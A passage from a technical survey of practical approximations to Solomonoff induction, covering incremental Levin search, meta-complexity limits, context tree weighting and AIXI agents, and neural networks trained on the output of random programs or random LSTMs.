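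Extending the table is hard because a sixth state would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600. For longer strings, Zenil and colleagues split the string into short blocks, look up each one, and combine the results, counting repeated blocks for less. This method misses any pattern that spans many blocks without repeating, such as the digits of π. The tables measure the complexity of strings of about a dozen digits, which is too little history for most prediction.

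### Reusing earlier solutions

The 60-bit programs within reach can do more in a language that suits the problem. If a language has 64 equally likely instructions, each takes six bits, so a 60-bit program has ten instructions. An instruction that experience has made more likely takes fewer bits. Solomonoff planned to train a machine on a series of problems and let it adjust these probabilities itself.

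Each problem in the series consists of an input and the required output, and the machine searches for a function that turns one into the other. It writes candidates in a language such as Lisp, and at the start it treats all the choices that the language's grammar allows at any point as equally likely. Levin search then tests candidates, with their probabilities in place of 2^-|p|. After each success, a compressor looks for patterns in all the solutions so far, and its predictions become the probabilities for the next search. (Recent systems use a language model to guide the search instead.)

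Solomonoff calculates how much search time this could save. If a test takes a microsecond and the solution has a probability of 10^-16, the search takes about 10^10 seconds, which he gives as about 330 years. If the compressor halves the solution's length in bits, the probability rises to 10^-8 and the search takes 1.7 minutes. One compressor had shrunk a file of Lisp code by a factor of 6.33, but much of that came from shortening long function names, which doesn't help to find solutions. He guesses that the useful factor is between two and three, and he expects to reach it only after a long series of problems.

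The order of the problems matters as much as the compressor. Solomonoff divides the time needed to test a known solution by the probability that the machine assigns to it, and calls the result the "conceptual jump size". The trainer can use this to estimate how long the machine would need to find the solution, and add easier problems wherever a jump is too large. Solomonoff gives no test results and had worked mainly on problem series in elementary algebra. He nevertheless calls the plan adequate for building artificial general intelligence, and attributes any failure to a poor problem series or a poor method of updating. A builder would have to invent both, so the claim is weak without a demonstration.

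Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) tested incremental search. It stores successful programs so that later ones can reuse them. It spends half its time extending the latest successful program and half trying new programs that must solve every problem so far. If old solutions are misleading, this division wastes only about half the time. According to Solomonoff, OOPS sets the probabilities of instructions by counting how often each has occurred, regardless of context.

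In Schmidhuber's main experiment, OOPS learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, for up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks takes more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program generates them all. OOPS had first trained on a simpler task, printing n ones followed by n twos, and reused what it learned. This shows that search can find a short program with a very long output, though the language already included an instruction for moving a disk.

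Özkural ran a smaller test in the programming language Scheme. His system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds with updating and 7,150 seconds without it, so updating made it about 29 times as fast. On one problem, computing the fourth power of a number, it defined a squaring function and applied it twice, which made the search 272 times as fast.

He also derives the maximum speedup, which is 2^I when earlier solutions share I bits of information with the new one, ignoring the time needed to update and to recall old solutions. A 272-fold speedup corresponds to about eight shared bits. Forty would reduce the 40 million years in the table to 20 minutes. Search time still grows exponentially with the number of bits that earlier solutions don't supply, so the method works only where someone can arrange a path of small steps to the target.

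### If short descriptions were easy to detect

All these methods still try candidate programs. A fast algorithm that could detect whether data have a short description, without trying programs one by one, might avoid the exponential search altogether.

Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K(x), which has no time limit, it is computable, though trying every candidate program takes exponential time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (October 2026), a survey, considers what would follow if a randomised algorithm could estimate this length in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Given x and t, the algorithm would usually return a number between K(x) and slightly more than K^t(x). It would not have to find the program itself.

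Under this assumption, a predictor can efficiently predict every source that a program of at most s bits, deterministic or randomized, can generate within t steps. It comes within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the positions. Its running time is polynomial in s, t, the sequence length, 1/ε and 1/δ, so it no longer includes the factor 2^s.

According to the known proof, the efficient predictor needs more data than Solomonoff induction, about s/(ε⁶δ⁵) digits instead of s/(ε²δ), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, that is 10^14 digits instead of 10^6. Whether the efficient predictor can work with as little data as Solomonoff induction is an open problem.

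The proof depends on how the predictor uses the past. The predictor could draw random programs and keep only outputs that begin with the whole sequence so far, but known efficient methods for this take time exponential in the sequence's computational depth. Computational depth is roughly how much longer a program for the sequence must be if it also has to run fast. Some sequences from an s-bit source have a depth of order s, which would bring back the factor 2^s.

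The proof therefore divides the sequence into blocks. Candidate programs may read all completed blocks as extra input that isn't counted as part of the program, and they have to match only the beginning of the current block. The depths of the blocks add up to no more than the order of s plus a small amount per block. With enough blocks, most have little depth and can be predicted quickly.

Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt the assumption. It relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. An efficient estimator of K^t could distinguish them, because a million bits generated from a 256-bit key can be described in perhaps a few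 thousand bits, by giving the generator and the key, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. So if the estimator exists, secure generators and one-way functions do not.

Solomonoff induction would lose at most a few thousand bits on the pseudorandom string and would then predict nearly every digit, but if the generator is secure, no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than guessing. The same obstacle applies to tasks much easier than sequence prediction. The survey shows that one-way functions cannot exist if an efficient general method can do even slightly better than chance, averaged over functions and examples that efficient random processes generate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but anyone who trusts current cryptography should expect that they do, and therefore that no such method exists.

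These limits apply to methods that must work on every source with a short, fast program, including sources designed to hide a key. Practical machine learning has no such guarantee, so its success doesn't contradict them. Text and images may well be easier, but the theory hasn't shown that they are, and the survey says the theory gives no guarantees yet for actual language models. One of the survey's narrower results holds even if one-way functions exist. At a fixed level of accuracy, a family of sources can be efficiently generated one symbol at a time exactly when their output can be efficiently compressed as it arrives. This lets researchers study each kind of data separately.

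### Treating complexity as chance

Real data come from processes far too complex to reconstruct, and parts of the data may be as unpredictable as a pseudorandom string. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) argues that learned models handle this complexity because they can use probabilities to represent what they cannot calculate.

His argument rests on the difference between generating data and calculating their probabilities. Suppose a process picks x at random and prints f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. A fast program can generate this output, but calculating the correct probabilities for the digits after f(x) requires recovering x, which is hard by assumption. A network that predicts the next symbol must calculate probabilities quickly, so it cannot represent this process exactly.

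Fortnow's theorem applies to any efficiently computable distribution that gives no string too tiny a probability, a condition that neural networks normally meet. If such a distribution fits the output of a secure pseudorandom generator at least as well as a fair coin does, it must be almost identical to a fair coin. Its expected log loss on a million binary digits generated from a 256-bit key is therefore about a million bits. A predictor that used the generator's exact output distribution would have a loss of only 256 bits, but no efficient predictor can do appreciably better than a million.

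Fortnow concludes that learned models are strong because the distributions they can express are weak. The theorem supports this only in the extreme case where the data contain no pattern that an efficient program could use. It also assumes a model at least as good as the coin, without showing that training finds one. It doesn't explain how a network separates learnable patterns from the rest in ordinary data.

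Even so, the argument identifies an important difference between program search and models that output probabilities. A program that reproduces a whole file with a readable header and an encrypted body must contain either the 256-bit key or a digit-by-digit copy of the body, which makes it far too long for Levin search to find in practice. A model that outputs probabilities can learn the pattern of the header and give each digit of the body a probability of one half.

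## Exact averaging over a small class of models: context trees

Context tree weighting produces probabilities of this kind by averaging exactly over a restricted class of models, without searching for programs. Each model predicts the next digit from at most the last D digits. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens designed the method to compress data (*The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, 1995). Other researchers later used it as the world model of an agent that learns simple games from scratch.

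### How the average is computed

The simplest model in the class only counts digits. It gives a probability of

(ones + 1/2) / (total + 1)

that the next digit is a one. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. It starts at 1/2, and after four zeros it gives a one a probability of 1/10. Averaging over all possible biases of a coin, with extra weight on the strongly biased ones, produces the same numbers.

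Other models keep separate counts for different contexts, where a context is the last few digits. One model might keep one set of counts for when the last digit was 1, another for when the last two were 10, and another for when they were 00. If the maximum context length D is 1, there are two models, since a model either uses the last digit or doesn't. Each extra digit of context roughly squares the number of models, so there are 677 for D = 4 and about 2 × 10^45 for D = 8.

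Willems and colleagues avoid going through the models one by one. For a context s, let E(s) be the probability that the estimator gives to all the digits that have followed s so far, and let P(s) be the average of the probabilities that all the models give to those digits. If s already has D digits, P(s) = E(s). For a shorter context,

P(s) = ½ E(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the same context extended one digit further into the past. The first half of the sum stands for models that stop at s, and the second half for models that look further back. A model that looks further back can treat 0s and 1s independently, so multiplying their two averages covers every combination of treatments at once. The value of P for the empty context is then the exact average over all the models.

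Each decision to stop or to look further back halves a model's weight, except at depth D, where there is nothing to decide. With D = 3, the model with the contexts 1, 10 and 00 takes five decisions and has weight 1/32, while the model that ignores context has weight 1/2. Small trees therefore start with more weight, much as short programs do in Solomonoff induction.

A new digit changes the counts only for contexts that match the digits just before it. There is one such context for each length from 0 to D, so each digit requires D + 1 updates. With D = 8, nine updates per digit are enough to average over 2 × 10^45 models.

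### An alternating sequence

Suppose the sequence is 01010101, the digit before it was a 1, and D = 1. The model without context assigns the eight digits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 and 7/16. Their product is about 0.00107, a loss of 9.9 bits. A fair-coin model would lose only 8 bits. The extra 1.9 bits come from estimating a bias that isn't there.

In the model with context, four zeros follow a 1 and four ones follow a 0. In each context the estimator gives the digits a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 35/128. The product for the two contexts is about 0.075, a loss of 3.7 bits. The mixture gives the digits half of 0.00107, from the model without context, plus half of 0.075. The total is 0.038, a loss of 4.7 bits, which is one bit more than for the model with context because the right model wasn't known in advance. After these eight digits, the model with context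 has 98.6% of the posterior weight, and the mixture gives a ninth digit of 0 a probability of 0.89.

Willems and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a tree has S contexts and takes G decisions to specify. On any sequence of T digits, where T is at least S, the mixture loses at most

G + S × (½ log2(T/S) + 1)

bits more than that tree would with the best possible probability for each context, chosen in hindsight. For the three-context model with D = 3, this is less than 36 bits over a million digits. The bound needs no assumption about where the digits come from, and it matches a lower limit that Jorma Rissanen had proved for sources of this type. Unlike Solomonoff's bound it grows with the length of the sequence, though only logarithmically, because each context has a probability to be estimated ever more precisely.

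### A pattern that no bounded context captures

The predictor with three hypotheses could never learn the sequence that repeats "eight ones and a zero". A context tree with D = 8 learns it quickly. With D = 7 it fails on the context of seven ones, which comes up twice in every nine digits, followed once by a one and once by a zero. The predictor therefore loses about two bits per cycle forever.

A larger D solves that case, but no D is large enough for some simple patterns. For example, writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on one after another gives 11011100101... In the long run, every string of D digits in this sequence is followed by a zero as often as by a one. All the estimators' predictions therefore tend towards 1/2, and the loss approaches one bit per digit, the same as for a fair coin. A short program prints the whole sequence, so Solomonoff induction has a finite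 total loss on it.

Willems later removed the limit on D and showed that the method then achieves the best possible compression rate for any stationary and ergodic source. Roughly, this is a source whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any long enough sample. The binary count isn't such a source, since its numbers keep getting longer.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls context tree weighting "an efficient approximation of Solomonoff". This is fair if "approximation" means restricting the hypotheses, but not if it means staying close to the universal mixture's predictions, as the binary count shows.

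### AIXI

A predictor of this kind can also predict the results of actions. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI uses the universal mixture to predict what its actions will lead to and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In each cycle t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept x_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. A program q now represents a possible environment, which reads the actions and prints the percepts. AIXI chooses the a_t that maximises

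Σ_{x_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{x_{t+1}} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{x_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) × Σ_q 2^-|q|.

The last sum runs over the programs that print all the percepts up to cycle t + m when they read the corresponding actions, so it excludes every environment inconsistent with the agent's past. The rest of the expression extends m cycles ahead, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the best action at each of the agent's choices. AIXI inherits the mixture's incomputability and its dependence on the reference machine. The agent also lies outside the class of environments it considers.

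The decision problem Tiger shows why the maxima and averages alternate. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the other door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and opening is worth about +6.7. An agent that plans several steps ahead will give up points to listen, because it takes into account what it would do after each possible report.

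### A computable version

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) made both halves of AIXI computable. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal mixture with context trees. It writes every percept in binary and uses one tree for each bit. The contexts include actions, but the trees don't predict them.

Planning needs a shortcut too. In the largest test environment, a version of the video game Pacman, the agent has 4 actions and 2^16 possible observations, so an exact search only four cycles ahead would have about 5 × 10^21 branches. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses its trees as a simulator and samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures. Where a simulation reaches a history h that the search has stored, it tries the action a with the highest value of

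V + C √(log T(h) / T(ha)).

Here V is the average reward found so far after taking a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of visits, and C is a constant. The second term favours rarely tried actions. Once a simulation goes beyond the stored histories, it chooses actions at random until it reaches the planning horizon. The search then uses the total reward to update the averages along the simulation's path. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimates converge to those of the exact search.

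AIXI would explore whenever the information gained was worth the reward given up. A planner that looks only a few cycles ahead rarely accounts for that benefit, so Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions at a rate that declined over time.

The agent started each test without the rules. The table gives the resources it needed for near-optimal play in eight small environments, and its average reward per cycle once exploration was switched off.

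| Environment | Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find the goal among four cells that look alike | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | Find the cheese when some places look the same | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen, then choose a door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | Listen while seated, stand up, then choose | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
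| 4×4 Grid | Reach one corner with no view of the position | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn Poker | Play a three-card poker game against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, a player who listens until one door has two more reports than the other averages about 1.08 points per cycle, so the agent's 1.12 is as good as that strategy, allowing for luck. In Kuhn Poker, the agent reached the best possible average of 1/18, or about 0.056, but needed five million cycles for a game with three cards. Context trees share little information between contexts, so the agent has to learn many situations separately.

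The agent took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per decision on a workstation of the time. It matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could be compared. Veness and colleagues also replaced the planner with a simpler one that compares only the immediate actions and plays randomly after that. This made little or no difference in most environments, but in Extended Tiger the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They concluded that most of their tests depended more on an accurate model than on deep planning.

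Pacman was much harder, with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent saw only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough indication of how close food was. Its score rose with more experience and more search. It learned to avoid walls, seek food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill (though Veness and colleagues list no reward for catching a ghost). It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghost in view.

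The short context may explain this. The trees used the last 96 bits as context, and each cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits for the action, observation and reward. The agent could therefore remember fewer than four cycles, and it planned only four ahead. In an empty corridor, there may be nothing within that range to favour one direction over the other.

The theory has a similar limit. Veness and colleagues show that the agent's value estimates converge if each percept depends only on a fixed number of past cycles. Their argument that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum also requires that no mistake is permanent, and they acknowledge that this argument isn't completely rigorous. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

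### Better contexts and new models

A tree can branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, such as "has the agent seen food in the last fifty moves?", instead of on the most recent bits, and the recursion still gives an exact average. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built an agent this way in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, with the questions written in a formal logic.

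A large list of questions makes the tree too big, so their agent first selects the useful ones. It draws random subsets of the list, removes any question that does not affect whether a given reward is unusually likely, and keeps the questions that most often remain. An earlier criterion for choosing such questions gave equal importance to predicting the rewards and the answers. Yang-Zhao and colleagues dropped the second part because an answer can be easy to predict but irrelevant to reward. This is a modest form of goal-directed modelling, since the reward now influences what the model represents, though the designer still has to write the list. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, which record who can infect whom, and report that the results support the approach.

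If the list lacks the question that matters, more data won't supply it. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a human operator add models while the agent is running, and old models can be dropped to make room. It is hard to decide how much weight a new model should get. In the simplest setting of the method, every bit of loss halves a model's weight. Once the existing models have each accumulated about 500 bits of loss, a new model that entered with no recorded loss would outweigh them by a factor of about 2^500, however bad it was.

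The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, instead treats a new model as if it had predicted exactly as well as the agent itself up to that point. Suppose the agent has lost 500 bits and its best model 495. With equal initial weights, the new model starts with 1/32 of the best model's weight. If it then loses one bit less per cycle than the best model, their weights are equal after five cycles, and the new model's is about 30,000 times as large after twenty. Only errors in predicting reward count towards the loss, so a model that predicts everything else badly can still come to dominate. The paper reports that in tests, which again included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to new models that improved its performance.

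*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further and drops the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The computable version, AIQI-CTW, makes these predictions with context trees and does no planning. The total for an action is known only several cycles later, so the agent inserts past totals into its history at intervals and uses several sets of trees in rotation.

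Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW did better in all three for the same computing time. To keep the running time manageable, they ran MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000 cycles, against 100,000 for AIQI-CTW, and limited it to 40 simulations per decision in the grid. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment therefore shows how much computation planning takes, but gives little evidence about which agent would eventually play better.

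An agent that predicts only rewards can choose worse actions when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with an example like this one. A task gives 1 point if the player makes a series of correct moves, and nothing if the player starts the series but slips. Any other first move always gives 0.3 points. If the past player completed the series in 15% of attempts, starting it earned only 0.15 points on average, so AIQI learns to prefer the 0.3. An agent could work out from the same history that a player who never slips would earn the full point, but only if it had a model of the environment.

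### What the restriction buys

Wider classes tend to lose the independence between branches that makes exact averaging fast here. Veness and colleagues considered three larger classes that Willems and his co-authors had proposed, and found that the time per prediction would grow exponentially with D. Within the original class, extra computation is easy to use, since doubling D only about doubles the work per digit, but no amount of it will enable the method to learn to count in binary. The later agents widen the class by changing the questions or the models, and people supply most of these. A tree whose questions included "would counting in binary give a one next?" would learn the binary count within a few digits, but only because the person who wrote the question had already worked out the pattern.

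## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

Context tree weighting computes an exact average only over sources with a short memory. A trained neural network can only approximate an average, but it may do so over a much wider class of sources, including classes for which the exact average cannot be computed.

### Why log loss leads to a mixture

Suppose the training data are 1,600 sequences, half of them all ones and half from a fair coin, with no labels to tell them apart. About 100 of the coin's 800 sequences begin with three ones, so 900 sequences share that beginning, and about 850 of those have a one as their fourth digit. The network has to give a single probability p of a one after "111", whichever source is behind it. Its average loss there is

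−(17/18) log2 p − (1/18) log2(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 17/18 (about 0.944), where it is 0.31 bits. An answer of 0.99 would raise it to 0.38 bits, and 0.8 would raise it to 0.43 bits. Bayes' rule also gives 17/18. After three ones, the posterior is 8/9 for "all ones" and 1/9 for the coin, and 8/9 plus half of 1/9 is 17/18.

Among training sequences that share a history, the proportion from each source is that source's posterior probability, whatever the set of sources. The proportion that continue with a one is therefore the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. So a network with the lowest possible loss at every history predicts exactly as the Bayesian mixture does, with each source's prior weight equal to its frequency in the training data.

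To predict in this way, the network's internal state must track whatever in the sequence helps to identify the source. Genewein and colleagues review experiments that tested for this. Networks trained on coins with random biases gave the same predictions as the exact Bayesian formula, and researchers could match the networks' internal states to running counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 flips, the networks' total loss came within about a hundredth of a bit of the exact algorithm's, and their predictions adjusted quickly after each change. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, and so does the exact algorithm for the first pattern.

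The mixture therefore comes from the data, so training on coins leads to a mixture of coins. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to deriving Solomonoff induction from the training objective because log loss alone doesn't make the mixture universal, but it allows that a trained network may still contain a bounded approximation to Solomonoff induction. Getting the universal mixture requires data drawn from something close to it, and showing that the network has learned it requires separate evidence.

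### Running the programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues produced such data by running random programs on a machine they call BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language from 1993. The machine has a working tape of 200 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16, and seven instructions that move one cell left or right, add or subtract one, print the current cell, and open or close a loop that repeats until the current cell is zero. The program +[.] adds one to the first cell and then prints it repeatedly. If all instructions are equally likely, this program comes up on average once in 7^4 = 2,401 tries, so it is equivalent to a program of about 11 bits.

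The sampler draws each instruction only when the run reaches it, so it never generates code that doesn't run. It skips unmatched closing brackets, which makes every string of instructions a valid program. A run stops after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols, and the step limit also restricts programs to at most 1,000 instructions. If a program prints fewer than 256 symbols, the missing ones don't count towards the loss. The training target is then a bounded universal mixture, rescaled so that the probabilities for the next symbol add up to one.

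Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. Four were recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what came before: a plain version, the LSTM, which has finer control over what stays in memory, and two versions with an external memory, either a stack or a tape. The fifth was the transformer, which can use every earlier symbol in its context window and is the basis of current language models. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each training run used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

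### Results on three kinds of data

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs and, separately, on random context trees up to 24 digits deep, because context tree weighting is the optimal predictor for these trees. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 digits, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting and the largest LSTM came close. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst.

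This is the clearest evidence that training can reach a mixture over a very large class, but most of the test was easy. Half of the random trees have no branches, so they are just biased coins, and in about 70% the next digit depends on at most the previous two. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that the networks did about equally well at all tree depths but had trouble with contexts of medium length. Contexts of 11 digits or more were too rare to measure reliably.

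They also trained networks on 15 small computing tasks, including reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The tasks come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory they need, such as a fixed number of states, a stack or a tape. Each network had to learn all 15. Each sequence was a series of worked examples of one task. Only the answers counted, because the questions were random. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

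Nobody can compute the optimal predictions for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the optimal predictor's loss. They took the program behind each sequence, deleted the instructions that had no effect, and counted log2 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. Every network's average loss was below this limit, although none of the networks had access to the programs.

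This limit is loose, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge. Many programs print the same sequence, and the optimal predictor benefits from their combined weight. For a row of ones, the limit based on +[.] leaves out >+[.], <+[.] and countless others. Beating the limit therefore shows that the networks learned a lot about the programs' output, but not how close they came to the mixture. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, makes the general point that work of this kind doesn't certify the gap for any network in actual use.

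Larger networks did better on all three kinds of data. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained only on random programs could predict the other two kinds. Of these networks, the transformers did best on the 15 tasks and the LSTMs did best on the context trees. Both did better than uniform guessing, but that is a weak baseline, and the paper describes the gain in accuracy on the 15 tasks as small.

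### Most random programs are dull

One likely reason for the small gain is that most random programs print nothing or something very regular. Only about one in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, so the 64 million training sequences contained about 13,000 irregular ones.

Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a sampler can favour interesting programs and still produce a universal mixture. The sampling distribution must be computable and give every finite string of instructions a positive probability, but it must not give any single infinite program a positive probability. The resulting mixture is the universal mixture for some other reference machine. The probabilities of a string's one-instruction extensions must also sum to the probability of the string itself. If a program of n bits had weight 4^-n instead of 2^-n, the programs that copy their own remaining bits to the output could no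 longer model a fair coin. On a sequence of coin flips, the mixture would infinitely often give the actual next digit a probability below one third.

To use this theorem, they filtered out the uninteresting sequences and recorded which instructions tended to follow which in the programs that produced the rest. A sampler based on these statistics used the print instruction nearly twice as often and almost never wrote pairs of instructions that cancel, such as adding one and then subtracting one. The share of interesting programs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, a 137-fold gain. They expected the new data to improve the networks' predictions, but had not yet retrained the networks when they released the paper in January 2024.

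The theorem doesn't determine which programs to favour, and here a person's judgement of which sequences are dull determined the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal alternative, in which the learner starts with a prior over distributions of programs and updates it as data come in. This is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

### Random networks instead of random programs

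In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the programs with small neural networks that have random weights. Each network is an LSTM that reads a sequence of 512 characters and writes a new one. The first inputs are sequences of random characters and sequences of a single repeated character. The outputs go into a store from which later LSTMs take their input, so some sequences have passed through many random networks, each of which may add structure. Bloem trained transformers of 16 to 34 layers on about 20 million of these sequences, then tested them on other kinds of data.

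A predictor that guesses uniformly among the 256 possible characters loses 8 bits per character. Bloem also used a harder baseline, a model that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones, using frequencies from the same 512-character context. His transformers clearly beat this baseline on English Wikipedia, a German book and computer code without any training on real data, and larger transformers did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues had not tested their networks on real data.

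The transformers did worse on simple artificial sources, and on most of them they did no better than the baseline. One source repeatedly prints six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. A perfect predictor would have a loss of half a bit per character, but the transformers didn't learn the rule. Another source counts upwards in decimal from a random starting point, much like the binary count that context trees fail to predict. The best transformers were only slightly ahead of the baseline on this source, although a short program can predict nearly every digit after the first number or two. Bloem acknowledges that a universal model would have no trouble with such simple tasks.

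He then trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia and on the source code of Linux. It reached about the same final loss as a transformer trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer sequences. It also kept much of its ability on other kinds of data. Pretraining had used 20 million synthetic sequences, so, counting sequences alone, it would have to serve about twenty such tasks to make up for the number it used. Pretraining took five days on a single graphics processor for each of the two smaller models and about fifteen for the largest.

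Bloem also compared his method with the program sampler of Grau-Moya and colleagues, after raising the sampler's limits on memory, program length and time by factors of up to 250. The random LSTMs still gave better results than programs that took a similar time to generate. He suggests this may be because a graphics processor gets more computation out of an LSTM in the same time, or because LSTMs tend to produce patterns closer to those of natural text.

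Bloem's method also has a theoretical link to the universal mixture. A suitable LSTM can carry out one step of a universal computer, and a random LSTM does so with some positive probability p. With n + 2 passes through random networks, the data therefore include everything the computer can print in n steps. But all n networks must perform the right step, which has probability p^n. If p is one in a million, which is probably generous, the guarantee for a 1,000-step computation allows about 20,000 bits of excess loss, whereas uniform guessing loses only 4,096 bits on a whole 512-character sequence. Bloem notes that the guarantee weakens exponentially with n, and he doesn't claim that it extends to the unlimited mixture.

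### What happens when the limits are relaxed

Li and Teng point out that raising the limits on output, program length and running time leads a network towards universal prediction only if training succeeds well enough at each stage. Genewein and colleagues accept that some gap will always remain, because real transformers have a fixed context window and no data set covers the output of every program, but they expect the gap to shrink as networks grow.

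They express this by splitting a network's loss on a source into the source's own randomness, the mixture's excess loss over the source, and the network's gap from the mixture. Their formula for the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over data from the mixture. For data from a single source, the average should be over that source, and the gap can then be much larger, as Li and Teng's example with a rare beginning shows. The published reviews of the paper by Genewein and colleagues do not mention this problem. One reviewer pointed out a reversed inequality sign and a wrong symbol for the step limit, which the authors corrected, and the other had no objections.

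Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers' predictions deteriorated sharply just after symbol 256 and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs did best among the networks, while exact context tree weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers probably failed because they encode each symbol's position, and positions above 256 had never occurred in training.

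Suwandi points out that a network with no excess log loss only has to match the mixture on histories that occur in training. Training on longer sequences extends this to longer histories, but there is still a maximum length, while Solomonoff's guarantee is about infinite sequences.

The same limit applies to sources that were missing from the training data. If a source has positive weight in the mixture, some opening sequence will make the predictor favour it. For example, a network trained on coin flips gives heads a probability of about 0.7 after 70 heads and 30 tails. But no opening sequence can make the predictor favour a source that the mixture lacks. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open problem whether good opening sequences always exist for a universal predictor.

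Allowing longer programs adds little unless the number of samples grows sevenfold with each extra instruction, much as Levin search doubles its time with each extra bit. There are 7^9, or about 40 million, strings of nine instructions, so a particular one comes up less than twice, on average, in a training run of 64 million samples. A particular string of ten comes up in about one run out of four. The 137-fold gain from better sampling is equivalent to about two and a half extra instructions.

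A network doesn't have to be trained on every program, since what it learns from one loop may help it predict another. This is the main reason to hope that training will do better than blind search. The published results don't show how much this transfer helps. The networks' loss rose with program length, but the exact mixture's loss would also rise, by an unknown amount.

A program may run for hundreds of steps before it prints a symbol, but a six-layer transformer has only six layers of computation in which to predict that symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate that imitating s steps directly would take about s layers, each wide enough to follow many programs at once. Some computations need fewer layers. For example, a transformer can reproduce T steps of a finite-state machine with a number of layers that grows only with log T. A network can also do more sequential computation by writing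 out intermediate steps before it answers.

Chess provides an example of such a shortcut. In work that Genewein and colleagues review, a transformer learned to predict how Stockfish 16, a strong chess program, evaluated positions from 10 million games. The transformer then played well in positions that were not in its training data, without explicitly searching ahead. Even with 270 million weights, it did not fully match Stockfish.

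An architecture that could represent a computation may still fail to learn it. The recurrent networks with a tape seem to have the memory best suited to imitating a computer, but they were among the worst at learning context trees. Limited memory can also cause prediction losses that no amount of training removes. If a source prints 300 random binary digits and then repeats them forever, a transformer that can look back only 256 digits will lose about one bit on every digit, while the universal mixture would lose little more than 300 bits in total. Suwandi calculates the minimum gap that a limited context imposes.

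A higher time limit also admits programs that contain a pseudorandom generator and its key. If these generators are secure, an efficient network cannot distinguish their output from noise.

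## Language models as general-purpose predictors

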